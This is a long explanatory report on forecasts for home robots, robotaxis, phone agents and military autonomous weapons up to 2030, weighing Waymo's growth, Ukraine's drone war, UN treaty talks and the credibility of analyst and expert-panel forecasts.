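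Mapping a home is technically simple, and robot vacuum cleaners already do it, but what a robot learns about one family's cupboards helps only that family. A company that maps a street can use the map for thousands of passengers. Home robots also rely more on remote staff than robotaxis do. A Waymo needs help on a few rides in 100, while the home robot NEO needs an operator for every chore it hasn't learned. A home robot's cost is also harder to recover, because it may be idle most of the day, whereas a robotaxi can earn fares all day.

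Permits should delay home robots much less than self-driving cars. No city has to approve a machine that folds laundry in its owner's bedroom, and a robot that gets stuck there doesn't block traffic. Home robots can also move slowly, and those on wheels can usually stop safely when they are unsure, which a car on a freeway cannot do. Walking robots lose some of this advantage. Safety standards require industrial robots to have a button that cuts power to the motors, but a robot that needs power to balance may fall on someone nearby when the button is pressed.

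Home robots could therefore reach early customers with much less proof of safety than robotaxis needed. NEO's makers are selling it at a stage of development when Waymo still had people behind the wheel. Selling early does not shorten the work of making the robot reliable, though, and a serious injury could damage a home robot company as the 2023 accident damaged Cruise.

### Why smartphones and chatbots spread faster

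Smartphones needed new hardware, yet more than half of American adults had one within about six years of the iPhone's launch in 2007. They ran on existing mobile networks, and most buyers would have replaced their old phones anyway. Smartphones also worked on the first day for nearly everyone, without a technician to install them.

ChatGPT spread even faster because users needed only a web browser, and OpenAI only had to add computing capacity to serve more of them. It was also useful before it was reliable. Someone who gets a bad answer can ask again, and a chatbot that is wrong one time in 20 may still save its user an hour, whereas a taxi that crashed on one ride in 20 would be too dangerous to use. OpenAI could therefore release ChatGPT early and improve it while millions of people used it, but Waymo had to do most of its learning before it could remove the driver.

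By this comparison, phone agents should spread almost as fast as chatbots for tasks that are easy to undo, such as finding a restaurant. Mistakes cost more when an agent can spend its owner's money unsupervised, so adoption for those tasks will probably look a little more like that of self-driving cars.

### Four speeds, and the pace of organisations

Brooks thinks people misjudge new technologies because they confuse four speeds: how quickly research ideas appear, hype builds, companies deploy a technology on a large scale, and fundamental changes pass through the world's economy. For self-driving cars, researchers had the main ideas working by 2007, and the hype peaked about ten years later. Large-scale deployment is only now beginning, and the effect on the economy is still tiny.

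His example of very fast deployment is SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. By his figures, its launches grew 38% a year for eight years, doubling roughly every 26 months. By contrast, the head of one humanoid company has said that its robots will be in 10% of American households by 2030, which would mean going from almost none today to about 13 million.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. They expect the pace of adoption to depend on how quickly people, firms and institutions change. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came almost 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had rearranged whole factories around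 electric power.

Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restate the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They now stress that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but still expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. "Keep the house tidy" is open-ended because families disagree about what tidy means.

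The history of robotaxis supports this argument only in part. Until about 2020 the cars were not reliable enough to enter service, however companies reorganised. Since then organisational change has mattered more. Waymo has had to set up depots, hire cleaners and remote staff, and train more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other first responders to deal with its cars. Home robots will also have to become reliable first and then get organisational support, and most are not yet reliable enough.

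### The case for a faster spread

Sevilla and Edelman, researchers at Epoch AI, argued the opposite in a 2025 podcast, saying that AI is spreading "extraordinarily fast" and that the obstacles people expect have mostly not appeared. Hundreds of millions of people already have ChatGPT on their phones, so a new ability can reach them the day it is ready, and the AI can help them fit that ability into their work.

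Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users exaggerates adoption. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. This is a fair objection to claims about the economy, but a much weaker one to the claim that agents will soon be on most people's phones. It has little bearing on robots, which can't be delivered by a software update.

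Driverless taxis provide better evidence on machines, and that evidence is more encouraging than Brooks's scorecard. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and about one year to drive the next 10 million. By the spring of 2026, it was driving that far in less than three weeks. Its fleet grew from 1,500 cars in May 2025 to 4,000 in October 2026, doubling about every 12 months. It has also opened in Denver, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), although Brooks had noted in January that it had promised nothing for cities with heavy snow.

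Brooks expected Waymo to go from five cities to ten in 2026, but it had reached 15 by October. He predicts that driverless services won't reach 50 major American cities before 2028, reasoning that Waymo would have to expand fivefold in 2027. From 15 cities, it would have to expand just over threefold. He will probably still be right, but by a smaller margin than he thought.

Waymo now wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026). To get there, it would have to double its fleet every six months, twice as fast as it has been growing. Demand may not keep up. Waymo's rides in California in September were up 50% from a year earlier, a rate at which they would double in about 20 months, and its total for the third quarter was 3% below the second quarter's.

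The fast growth also started late. Waymo took more than four years after opening in Phoenix in 2020 to reach 1,500 cars. If a home robot reached the same stage in 2027 and its numbers then grew at the same pace, fewer than 1,500 would be working unsupervised at the end of 2030. Home robots could spread faster once they can work without an operator, because their makers don't need to open one city at a time and factories can already build them by the tens of thousands.

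## How far will armed forces rely on autonomous machines by 2030?

Armed forces can tolerate failures that would put a robotaxi company out of business. A small attack drone costs a few hundred dollars and carries no passengers, and if it misses, the pilot launches another. The need to prove reliability delayed driverless cars for years, but it holds military machines back much less, at least where few civilians are nearby.

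By 2030 large armed forces will probably rely heavily on software that suggests targets and on drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with their pilots. It is much harder to predict how often they will let a machine choose the target. The war in Ukraine is giving them strong reasons to allow this, and a treaty is unlikely to forbid it by then.

### Who chooses the target

Software that analyses information and recommends targets has spread furthest, because armies can run it on ordinary computers. The US military's Maven Smart System puts satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports on one map, marks possible targets and suggests which unit could strike them. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American corps using it in exercises needed about 20 people for work that had taken some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Ukraine's defence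 ministry says its Avengers software spots 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in drone video.

A person still approves each target, but may give it little scrutiny. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name. The Israeli military disputed this account and said its analysts check every target independently.

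With automated final guidance, a pilot picks the target and the drone steers itself for the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen. A small computer on the drone finds the same patch of image in each new video frame and steers to keep it in the centre. The drone then no longer needs a radio signal, but it can lose the vehicle behind smoke or follow the wrong object. If the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance, a pilot who has lost the video can't call off the attack.

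An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. Some types have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area and dives on radars it detects, and automatic guns on warships shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for sailors to react. These weapons look for objects with a distinctive signal, which is far easier than telling a soldier from a farmer.

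There is much less evidence of machines choosing people as targets. UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link, but did not establish that one had selected and killed a person on its own. Activists say drones that can strike independently have been used in a few conflicts but not widely deployed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

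In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls autonomous weapons "already a reality" and says they are spreading fast. The heads of the ICRC and the UN warn in a joint statement, quoted in The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, that the world is "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans. The two statements are consistent if most of the autonomous weapons now in use attack radars, missiles and vehicles rather than people.

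### Ukraine in numbers

In 2024, Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million first-person-view drones, which pilots steer by watching live video. It planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025, more than a quarter of the estimated world output of drones that year.

Very few of Ukraine's drones had automated final guidance at first. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported that Ukraine acquired about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, roughly 0.5% of its total. The American-German company Auterion then promised 33,000 guidance kits by the end of 2025, enough for less than 1% of the drones the ministry planned to buy that year, though Ukrainian companies make such kits too.

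In early 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence research institute, published the best independent estimate of how often ordinary drones hit. They reported that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. Even so, small drones accounted for about two thirds of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed.

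Ukrainian officials counted about 820,000 drone hits confirmed by video in 2025. If the army used all the drones the ministry planned to buy, it made about one hit for every five or six drones, a little below RUSI's range. The comparison is rough because the count also includes hits by larger drones that drop bombs and return. Units also earn points for confirmed hits and can exchange the points for equipment, so they have a reason to report as many hits as possible.

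The usual claim is that automated guidance raises drones' hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Bondar gives these figures, but they rest largely on what developers and soldiers told Ukrainian and foreign researchers, and manufacturers advertise similar numbers. Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison with equally skilled pilots on the same stretch of front.

Guidance would be worth buying even if it helped much less than that:

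cost per hit = price of a drone ÷ share of drones that hit

Suppose a drone costs $500 and hits its target 15% of the time, so each hit costs about $3,300. Adding a $100 guidance kit would cut that to $800 if it raised the hit rate to 75%, but only to $2,400 if it raised the rate to 25%.

### Jamming and the shortage of soldiers

Jamming is the main reason for automating the end of a drone's flight. Its radio signal weakens as the drone descends behind trees and buildings, and troops place jammers close to whatever they want to protect. Pilots therefore tend to lose contact just before impact, when steering matters most.

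Russia and Ukraine also get round jamming by controlling some drones through optical fibre, which keeps the pilot in control. The drone unwinds the fibre behind it, usually for 10 to 20 kilometres, and uses it to send video and receive commands. The spool adds weight, and the fibre can snag or break. But it gives the pilot a clear picture until the drone hits, so jamming alone doesn't force an army to let machines choose targets.

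A shortage of soldiers adds to the pressure to rely on autonomous machines. In January 2026 Ukraine's new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that the authorities were seeking some 2 million men for avoiding the draft. A drone with a fibre-optic cable or a guidance kit still occupies one pilot for most of its flight. To need fewer pilots, an army must have each operator manage many drones. If 20 drones each find a possible target within the same minute, the operator has three seconds for each, and the army must either slow the attack down or let the software decide.

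Ground robots save soldiers more directly by carrying ammunition and food to the front, bringing back the wounded and laying mines on roads where drones would attack any truck. Ukraine planned to supply its forces with up to 15,000 robots in 2025, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said in April 2026 that they had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. That would be about 240 missions a day along a front of more than 1,000 kilometres, useful but far too few to replace drivers and stretcher-bearers.

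Ukraine has also used ground robots in combat. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions north of Kharkiv with only ground robots and drones. In July 2025 another brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines with no Ukrainian infantry present. Both accounts come from the units themselves, which may exaggerate because they compete for recruits and donations. People steered most of the robots remotely, so the attacks suggest that machines can take soldiers' places at the front, but are weaker evidence that they can fight autonomously. The robots run on wheels or tracks, which are cheaper and sturdier than legs.

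### What governments have promised and delivered

The US Replicator programme is the clearest test of whether armed forces can field autonomous machines on an official schedule. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, promised several thousand cheap ones within 18 to 24 months, on a budget of about $500 million a year. By August 2025 the armed forces had reportedly received hundreds. According to the Wall Street Journal, some of the systems were unreliable, others were too expensive or too slow to build, and the defence department struggled to find software that could coordinate machines from different makers.

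The department moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. For the 2026 budget year, the department requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems of all kinds. For 2027, it requested about $54.6 billion for the new group alone, which had about $225 million the year before. Nearly all of the increase depended on a separate budget bill, but even a tenth of the request would be about five times what Replicator had for two years.

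Some drone spending buys aircraft that do not have to be autonomous. A separate American programme, Drone Dominance, has about $1 billion to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027, and soldiers can pilot these by remote control. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets that are meant to fly and manoeuvre by themselves alongside its fighters, while a person decides when to fire. Two prototypes flew in 2025, and the Air Force wants the aircraft in service before the end of the decade.

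China publishes much less. Its official defence budget for 2026 is about 1.9 trillion yuan, 7% more than in 2025, with no separate figure for autonomous systems. At a parade in September 2025, the army displayed uncrewed jets, large underwater drones and four-legged robots. But the government chose what to display, and China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders know little about how well its machines would work in combat. The army has set broad modernisation goals for 2027 and 2035, and says it will make growing use of what it calls "intelligentised" warfare.

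European governments have focused on defending against drones as well as buying them. The European Commission aimed for its drone defence initiative to have initial capacity by the end of 2026 and be fully operational a year later. Britain's 2025 plans included more than £4 billion for autonomous systems over the current parliament. Both plans depend on many separate national purchases, and given what happened with Replicator, deliveries will probably be smaller and later than planned.

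### Would autonomous weapons make war more likely or less deadly?

In an August 2026 appeal, the ICRC objected to weapons "that make it easier to wage war". Leaders who expect few of their own soldiers to die face less opposition at home. The United States carried out strikes with human-piloted drones in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia for years with little public debate. But cheap machines also help a weaker country defend itself and may deter an attack. Ukraine has held off a larger army partly with drones. Autonomous weapons could make wars more or less frequent, probably depending on whether they help attackers or defenders more.

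Escalation is a more specific danger. If two navies patrol the same strait with uncrewed boats that fire when they detect an attack, a faulty sensor on one boat could start an exchange of fire that ends before either commander learns of it. RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. One wargame is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from CNAS, another American research institute, argued that Washington and Beijing could agree on steps to prevent such accidents without giving up new technology.

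It may also be unclear who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. The programmer didn't choose the victim, and the commander may not have known whom the weapon would find. Defenders of these weapons answer that the commander who launches one is responsible, as with a missile, but this is convincing only if the commander could predict roughly what the weapon would do. The UN and the ICRC therefore want to ban weapons whose effects the operator can't predict, as well as weapons that target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

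Supporters also argue that machines could kill fewer civilians, because they don't panic, tire or seek revenge. A guided drone that hits one vehicle does much less damage to a village than an artillery barrage. But hitting a target accurately is different from identifying it correctly. In 2003 software in American Patriot missile batteries misidentified a British and an American jet as missiles, and the batteries shot both down, killing three airmen.

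The risk to civilians depends greatly on how many of them are near the fighting. In a town with 50 soldiers and 1,000 civilians, a weapon that recognised 95% of soldiers and mistook 2% of civilians for soldiers would mark about 48 soldiers and 20 civilians as targets, so nearly a third of its targets would be civilians. On a stretch of front with 50 soldiers and five civilians, almost all its targets would be soldiers. The law also protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and a camera may not distinguish them from those still fighting.

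Saving soldiers' lives is the strongest argument for military robots, but it mostly supports machines that don't choose targets. A robot that carries ammunition keeps a driver out of danger without having to decide whom to shoot. Letting a drone select targets saves few additional lives if its pilot is already several kilometres behind the front, though it may help an army that is short of soldiers hold a line it would otherwise lose.

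### American rules and the dispute with Anthropic

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, does not require a human to approve every attack, though many people believe the United States has such a rule. The 2023 version calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which commanders can exercise when they decide where, when and against what kind of target to use a weapon. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive weapons that a person supervises are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. The directive is an internal policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress.

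In early 2026 the department and Anthropic clashed over whether a supplier could limit how the military used its AI. Anthropic had won a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, and the military used the company's Claude models on classified networks, mainly for analysis. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

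Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current AI was too unreliable to select and attack targets without people, though he accepted that such weapons might eventually be necessary for defence. The department replied that it had no interest in either use, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. The department's position has some merit, because voters can't remove a software company's managers, who could withdraw a tool during a war. But so does Amodei's, because limiting the military to lawful operations gives little protection when few laws deal specifically with autonomous weapons and the department writes its own directive on them.

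Anthropic refused to give way by the 27 February deadline. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the military six months to replace them. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department that it said included protections against the same two uses. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate order against the company while it considered the case.

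One company's refusal is a weak barrier to autonomous weapons, because the department could turn to another supplier almost at once. A drone can also follow a vehicle or recognise a tank without a large language model, using software that many small companies can supply.

### Why the UN talks produced no treaty

International negotiations on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement. At the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them, according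 to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Diplomats weakened the text over the final two days, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for Lex International, a group that supports a treaty. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, diplomats had removed the statement that the instrument would be binding, but the draft still included a proposal to negotiate one with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words too. By half past three, diplomats had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the prohibitions.

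States will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument and only then decide whether to make it legally binding. In *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, Farge (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to Russia's opposition, while Løvold also blames the United States. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary rules. The Swiss government, whose ambassador led the conference, called the result a "significant step forward".

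Even if the talks succeed, a binding protocol will probably come too late to affect armed forces before 2030. The convention's ban on blinding lasers took almost three years to come into force after states adopted it in 1995, and its protocol on unexploded munitions took three years. At the same pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would come into force around the end of 2031, and it would bind only the states that joined it.

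Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, where Russia would have no veto, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. The resulting treaty led many countries to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left it because they fear a Russian attack. The same fear would make it hard for them to give up autonomous weapons.

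China favours a ban on autonomous weapons more in words than in practice. Breaking Defense reports that Beijing tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can switch it off once it is running. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban and still build nearly everything it plans to. China and the United States both declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

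### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, two days before the Geneva conference ended. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's written report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement. In that report, Xi urges both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention weapons.

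Two earlier meetings did produce written statements. In 2024 the White House announced that Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*). After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, China published a list of results (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026).

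| Meeting | Form of the statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Written, by the White House | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Washington, September 2026 | Written, by China | Regular talks on AI, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and a planned memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Spoken, by Bessent | Human involvement in military decisions made with AI |
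| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Written, by China | AI safety and human control in general |

Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but then said that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. Under the second, narrower version, a general could order an attack and leave thousands of drones to choose their targets. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

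It would also be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner could remove the requirement with a software update. The incident channel and the crisis memorandum are more modest but could be more useful in the next few years, because they would help each side find out whether an attack was an accident.

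## Which forecasts for 2030 are credible?

*More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Bank of America expects makers to ship 1.2 million humanoid robots in 2030. ABI Research's *Humanoid Robot Market Value* forecasts 182,000 for the same year. Both forecasts come from professional analysts, but the first is more than six times the second.

A forecast deserves more weight if it names a measurable outcome and comes from someone who has a record others can check and does not profit much from a particular answer. A forecast about machines should also fit what factories can build. Based on component supply, Denain and Rivière estimate that factories could build roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030.

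Hardly any forecast meets all four criteria. The third is the least reliable, because forecasters who would profit from a boom have sometimes guessed too low.

### China's 90% target

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative*. The plan, known as "AI Plus", calls for the penetration of "new generation" smart terminals and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Smart terminals include AI phones and computers, connected cars, wearables, home devices and robots.

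The plan does not define the percentage, and the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, points out that Beijing has given no guidance on how to measure it. The centre takes the 70% to refer to use of devices and agents across key sectors of the economy, but the figure could equally refer to people, companies, devices sold or devices in use.

Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 92 own a phone with a built-in agent, 50 have tried the agent, 15 use it every week and three let it pay for things without checking. An official could truthfully report adoption as 92%, 50%, 15% or 3%. Only the 92% figure would meet the 2030 target, and it is the least informative about what agents do.

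Regions and institutions may also carry out the plan according to their own "specific conditions", so local officials will have much freedom to decide what to count. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, reads the percentages as signals to party officials and companies about where Beijing wants them to focus. She suggests that output per worker would measure success better than the number of robots deployed.

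Beijing's plans are still useful evidence for forecasts. The United States Studies Centre judges China's record on ten-year industrial plans to be decent but imperfect. Made in China 2025 helped the country become a leader in electric vehicles, renewable power and rail equipment, but its results in aviation and computer chips were more mixed. These plans worked best where the state could help companies increase production. But agents also need access to other companies' apps, and more than a year after the AI Plus plan appeared, 151 apps had refused access to Doubao's phone assistant.

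China will probably announce that it has met the 90% target, perhaps early. The announcement would be good evidence that most new devices come with AI features, but weak evidence that people let agents act for them.

### What companies promise

Company plans usually set targets that are easy to measure, and managers know things that outsiders don't, such as which factories they have paid for. But managers also need to attract investors and customers, which gives them a reason to overstate what they will achieve, and robotics companies have a poor record of meeting their targets.

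In January 2025 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla planned to build about 10,000 Optimus humanoids that year. He doubted it would build exactly that many but was confident of several thousand. Outside estimates of Tesla's output that year are in the hundreds. Musk now aims to start selling Optimus to the public by the end of 2027, though he has warned that the rollout will be "agonizingly slow".

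Forecasters on Metaculus (2024), a website where volunteers estimate the chances of future events, were more cautious. In October 2025, their middle estimate for when American consumers could buy a Tesla robot was May 2029. A few months earlier, they had given Tesla a 10% chance of building 1,000 autonomous humanoid robots of one model before 2028.

Some promises, such as robots in 10% of American households by 2030, are not credible because makers could not build enough machines. That target requires 13 million robots, and even if output climbed to 3 million a year by 2030, makers would have built far fewer in total. American households would also have to buy nearly all the robots made.

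AI companies' forecasts about software have held up much better. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected anything they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

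This suggests allowing for a delay of a year when Google or OpenAI announces a new ability for its phone agent, and a much longer delay when a robot maker promises a machine for every kitchen.

### Banks and market researchers

Analysts at banks and research firms publish the most precise figures for humanoids. The last column in this table shows how quickly output would have to double to meet each forecast, starting from Denain and Rivière's estimate of 16,000 robots in 2025.

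| Forecaster | Humanoids shipped in 2030 | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|
| ABI Research | 182,000 | 17 months |
| Smart Analytics Global | 500,000 | 12 months |
| IDC | 750,000 | 11 months |
| Bank of America | 1.2 million | 10 months |

All four forecasts are within the limits on production, so their early accuracy is a better guide to which are credible. ABI Research expected makers to ship 1,000 humanoids in 2025, but they built about 16 times as many. Its 2030 forecast of 182,000 therefore started from far too low a base. At the rate Counterpoint expects for this year, makers will pass that figure in 2028.

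Bank of America's forecast, by contrast, was too high. In March 2026 it predicted 90,000 shipments for the year, but Counterpoint had counted only 38,000 by the end of September. Makers would have to ship 52,000 in the last quarter to reach 90,000, more than three times as many as in the third quarter.

Morgan Stanley, by contrast, had to raise its forecast for China in 2026 from 28,000 humanoids to 50,000. The revision was sensible, because Chinese companies make nearly all the world's humanoids and had probably passed 28,000 by September. But a forecast that changes this much within a year mostly reflects recent sales, so it deserves little trust four years ahead.

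Forecasts of who will use humanoid robots look less credible than forecasts of how many will be built. Bank of America cites a Counterpoint projection that warehouses, carmakers and other factories will account for 72% of humanoid installations by 2027. Counterpoint counted 18% of shipments going to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to quadruple in little more than a year for the projection to hold.

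Banks earn fees when robot companies raise money, and research firms sell reports to the companies they cover. Both gain from excitement about a new market, but this has not always biased their forecasts upwards. *State of AI*, an annual review produced by an investment firm, predicted that investment in humanoids would weaken. *Why we were wrong about humanoids*, also from State of AI, reports that it rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. The reviewers say they misjudged investment but were right about the product. They now want to see whether customers renew their contracts and how often people have to help the robots.

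Established machines are much easier to forecast. Deloitte predicted that the number of industrial robots installed worldwide would pass 5 million in 2025, and the International Federation of Robotics later counted 5 million. Extending a steady trend by a year seldom produces a large error.

Headlines about "robots in 2030" can also mix these categories. ABI Research's *The Robotics Market Unveiled* forecasts nearly 13 million robots in circulation by 2030, about 70 times the firm's figure for humanoid shipments. The larger number includes industrial, mobile and other robots as well as humanoids, and it counts all machines in use rather than one year's deliveries.

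### What the expert panel expects

The most careful source of forecasts is the panel that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). They set it up to replace bold claims with forecasts that anyone can later check. Its 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, puts the same questions to about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

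Panelists answer new questions roughly every month. They give numbers or probabilities for particular dates and explain their reasoning in writing. The institute repeats some questions later, so it can see who was accurate and who has changed their mind.

In the first three surveys, conducted in 2025, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. Experts also expected generative AI to assist in 18% of American working hours, up from 4.1%, and 15% of adults to use AI for companionship or emotional support every day, up from 6%. The last two figures don't measure agents directly; an hour counts as assisted, for example, if a chatbot helps to write an email.

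The superforecasters expected only 8% of rides to be driverless, and the public 12%. Waymo's growth gives a way to compare these forecasts. It was giving about 150,000 paid rides a week in late 2024, so a share of 0.27% implies roughly 55 million ride-hailing trips a week in total:

trips per week ≈ 150,000 ÷ 0.0027 ≈ 55 million

If the total number of rides stays the same, a 20% share means 11 million driverless rides a week, about 22 times what Waymo provides now. Driverless rides would have to double every 11 months for four years to reach that share, or every 15 months to reach 8%. Waymo's fleet has been doubling about every 12 months, but its rides in California have grown more slowly, at a rate that would double them in 20 months. The experts' forecast of 20% is therefore possible but needs almost everything to go well, and the superforecasters' 8% seems closer to the middle of the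 range.

The panel has mostly underestimated how fast AI software would progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey in which the experts' median forecast for 2030 on a coding benchmark came true soon after the survey closed. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A mathematician at Anthropic proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's AI in November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

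The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that panelists surveyed in April and May expected AI to have more impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. On a ten-point scale of a technology's importance, where level 8 is comparable to electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

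In the same survey, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. By 8 May, METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the progress the experts had expected over eight months came within three weeks.

Those questions provide little evidence about robots. The panel's definition of artificial general intelligence, which the median expert expects by 2050, covers only non-physical work. The institute had also surveyed the panelists on robotics by then, and their answers should eventually show whether they underestimate the pace of progress there too.

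Even careful surveys can mislead readers who misunderstand the question. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But panelists had estimated what share of the panel would judge in 2030 that progress had been rapid. Someone who considers such progress unlikely could still expect a quarter of their colleagues to say it had happened. The institute corrected its wording after readers pointed out the error in comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

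### Metaculus on robots

Denain and Rivière released a series of questions on Metaculus alongside their study of robot production. Rivière also forecasts on the site as exmateriae, and his page shows the estimates as of December 2026.

| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Most drone deliveries in any year before 2031 | 500 million | 12 |
| Will one country's forces deploy 5,000 four-legged robots in a conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
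| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy 1 million ground robots in one year before 2031? | 25% | 53 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| Chinese makers' share of precision reducers at the end of 2030 | 67% | 11 |
| Date by which general-purpose robots can put up a small house without human help | August 2032 | 16 |

These questions are specific, and most forecasters have little to gain from the answer. The main weakness is that few people have answered them. With 12 forecasters, two or three newcomers can change the estimate substantially. The estimated probability of a $500 billion project moved by nine percentage points in one week.

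The forecasts may also be less independent than they look. The estimate of 500 million drone deliveries matches the number Amazon says it alone will make each year by the end of the decade, and the question's page lists Amazon's plan among the main reasons for the forecast. If Amazon is too optimistic, the estimate is probably too high.

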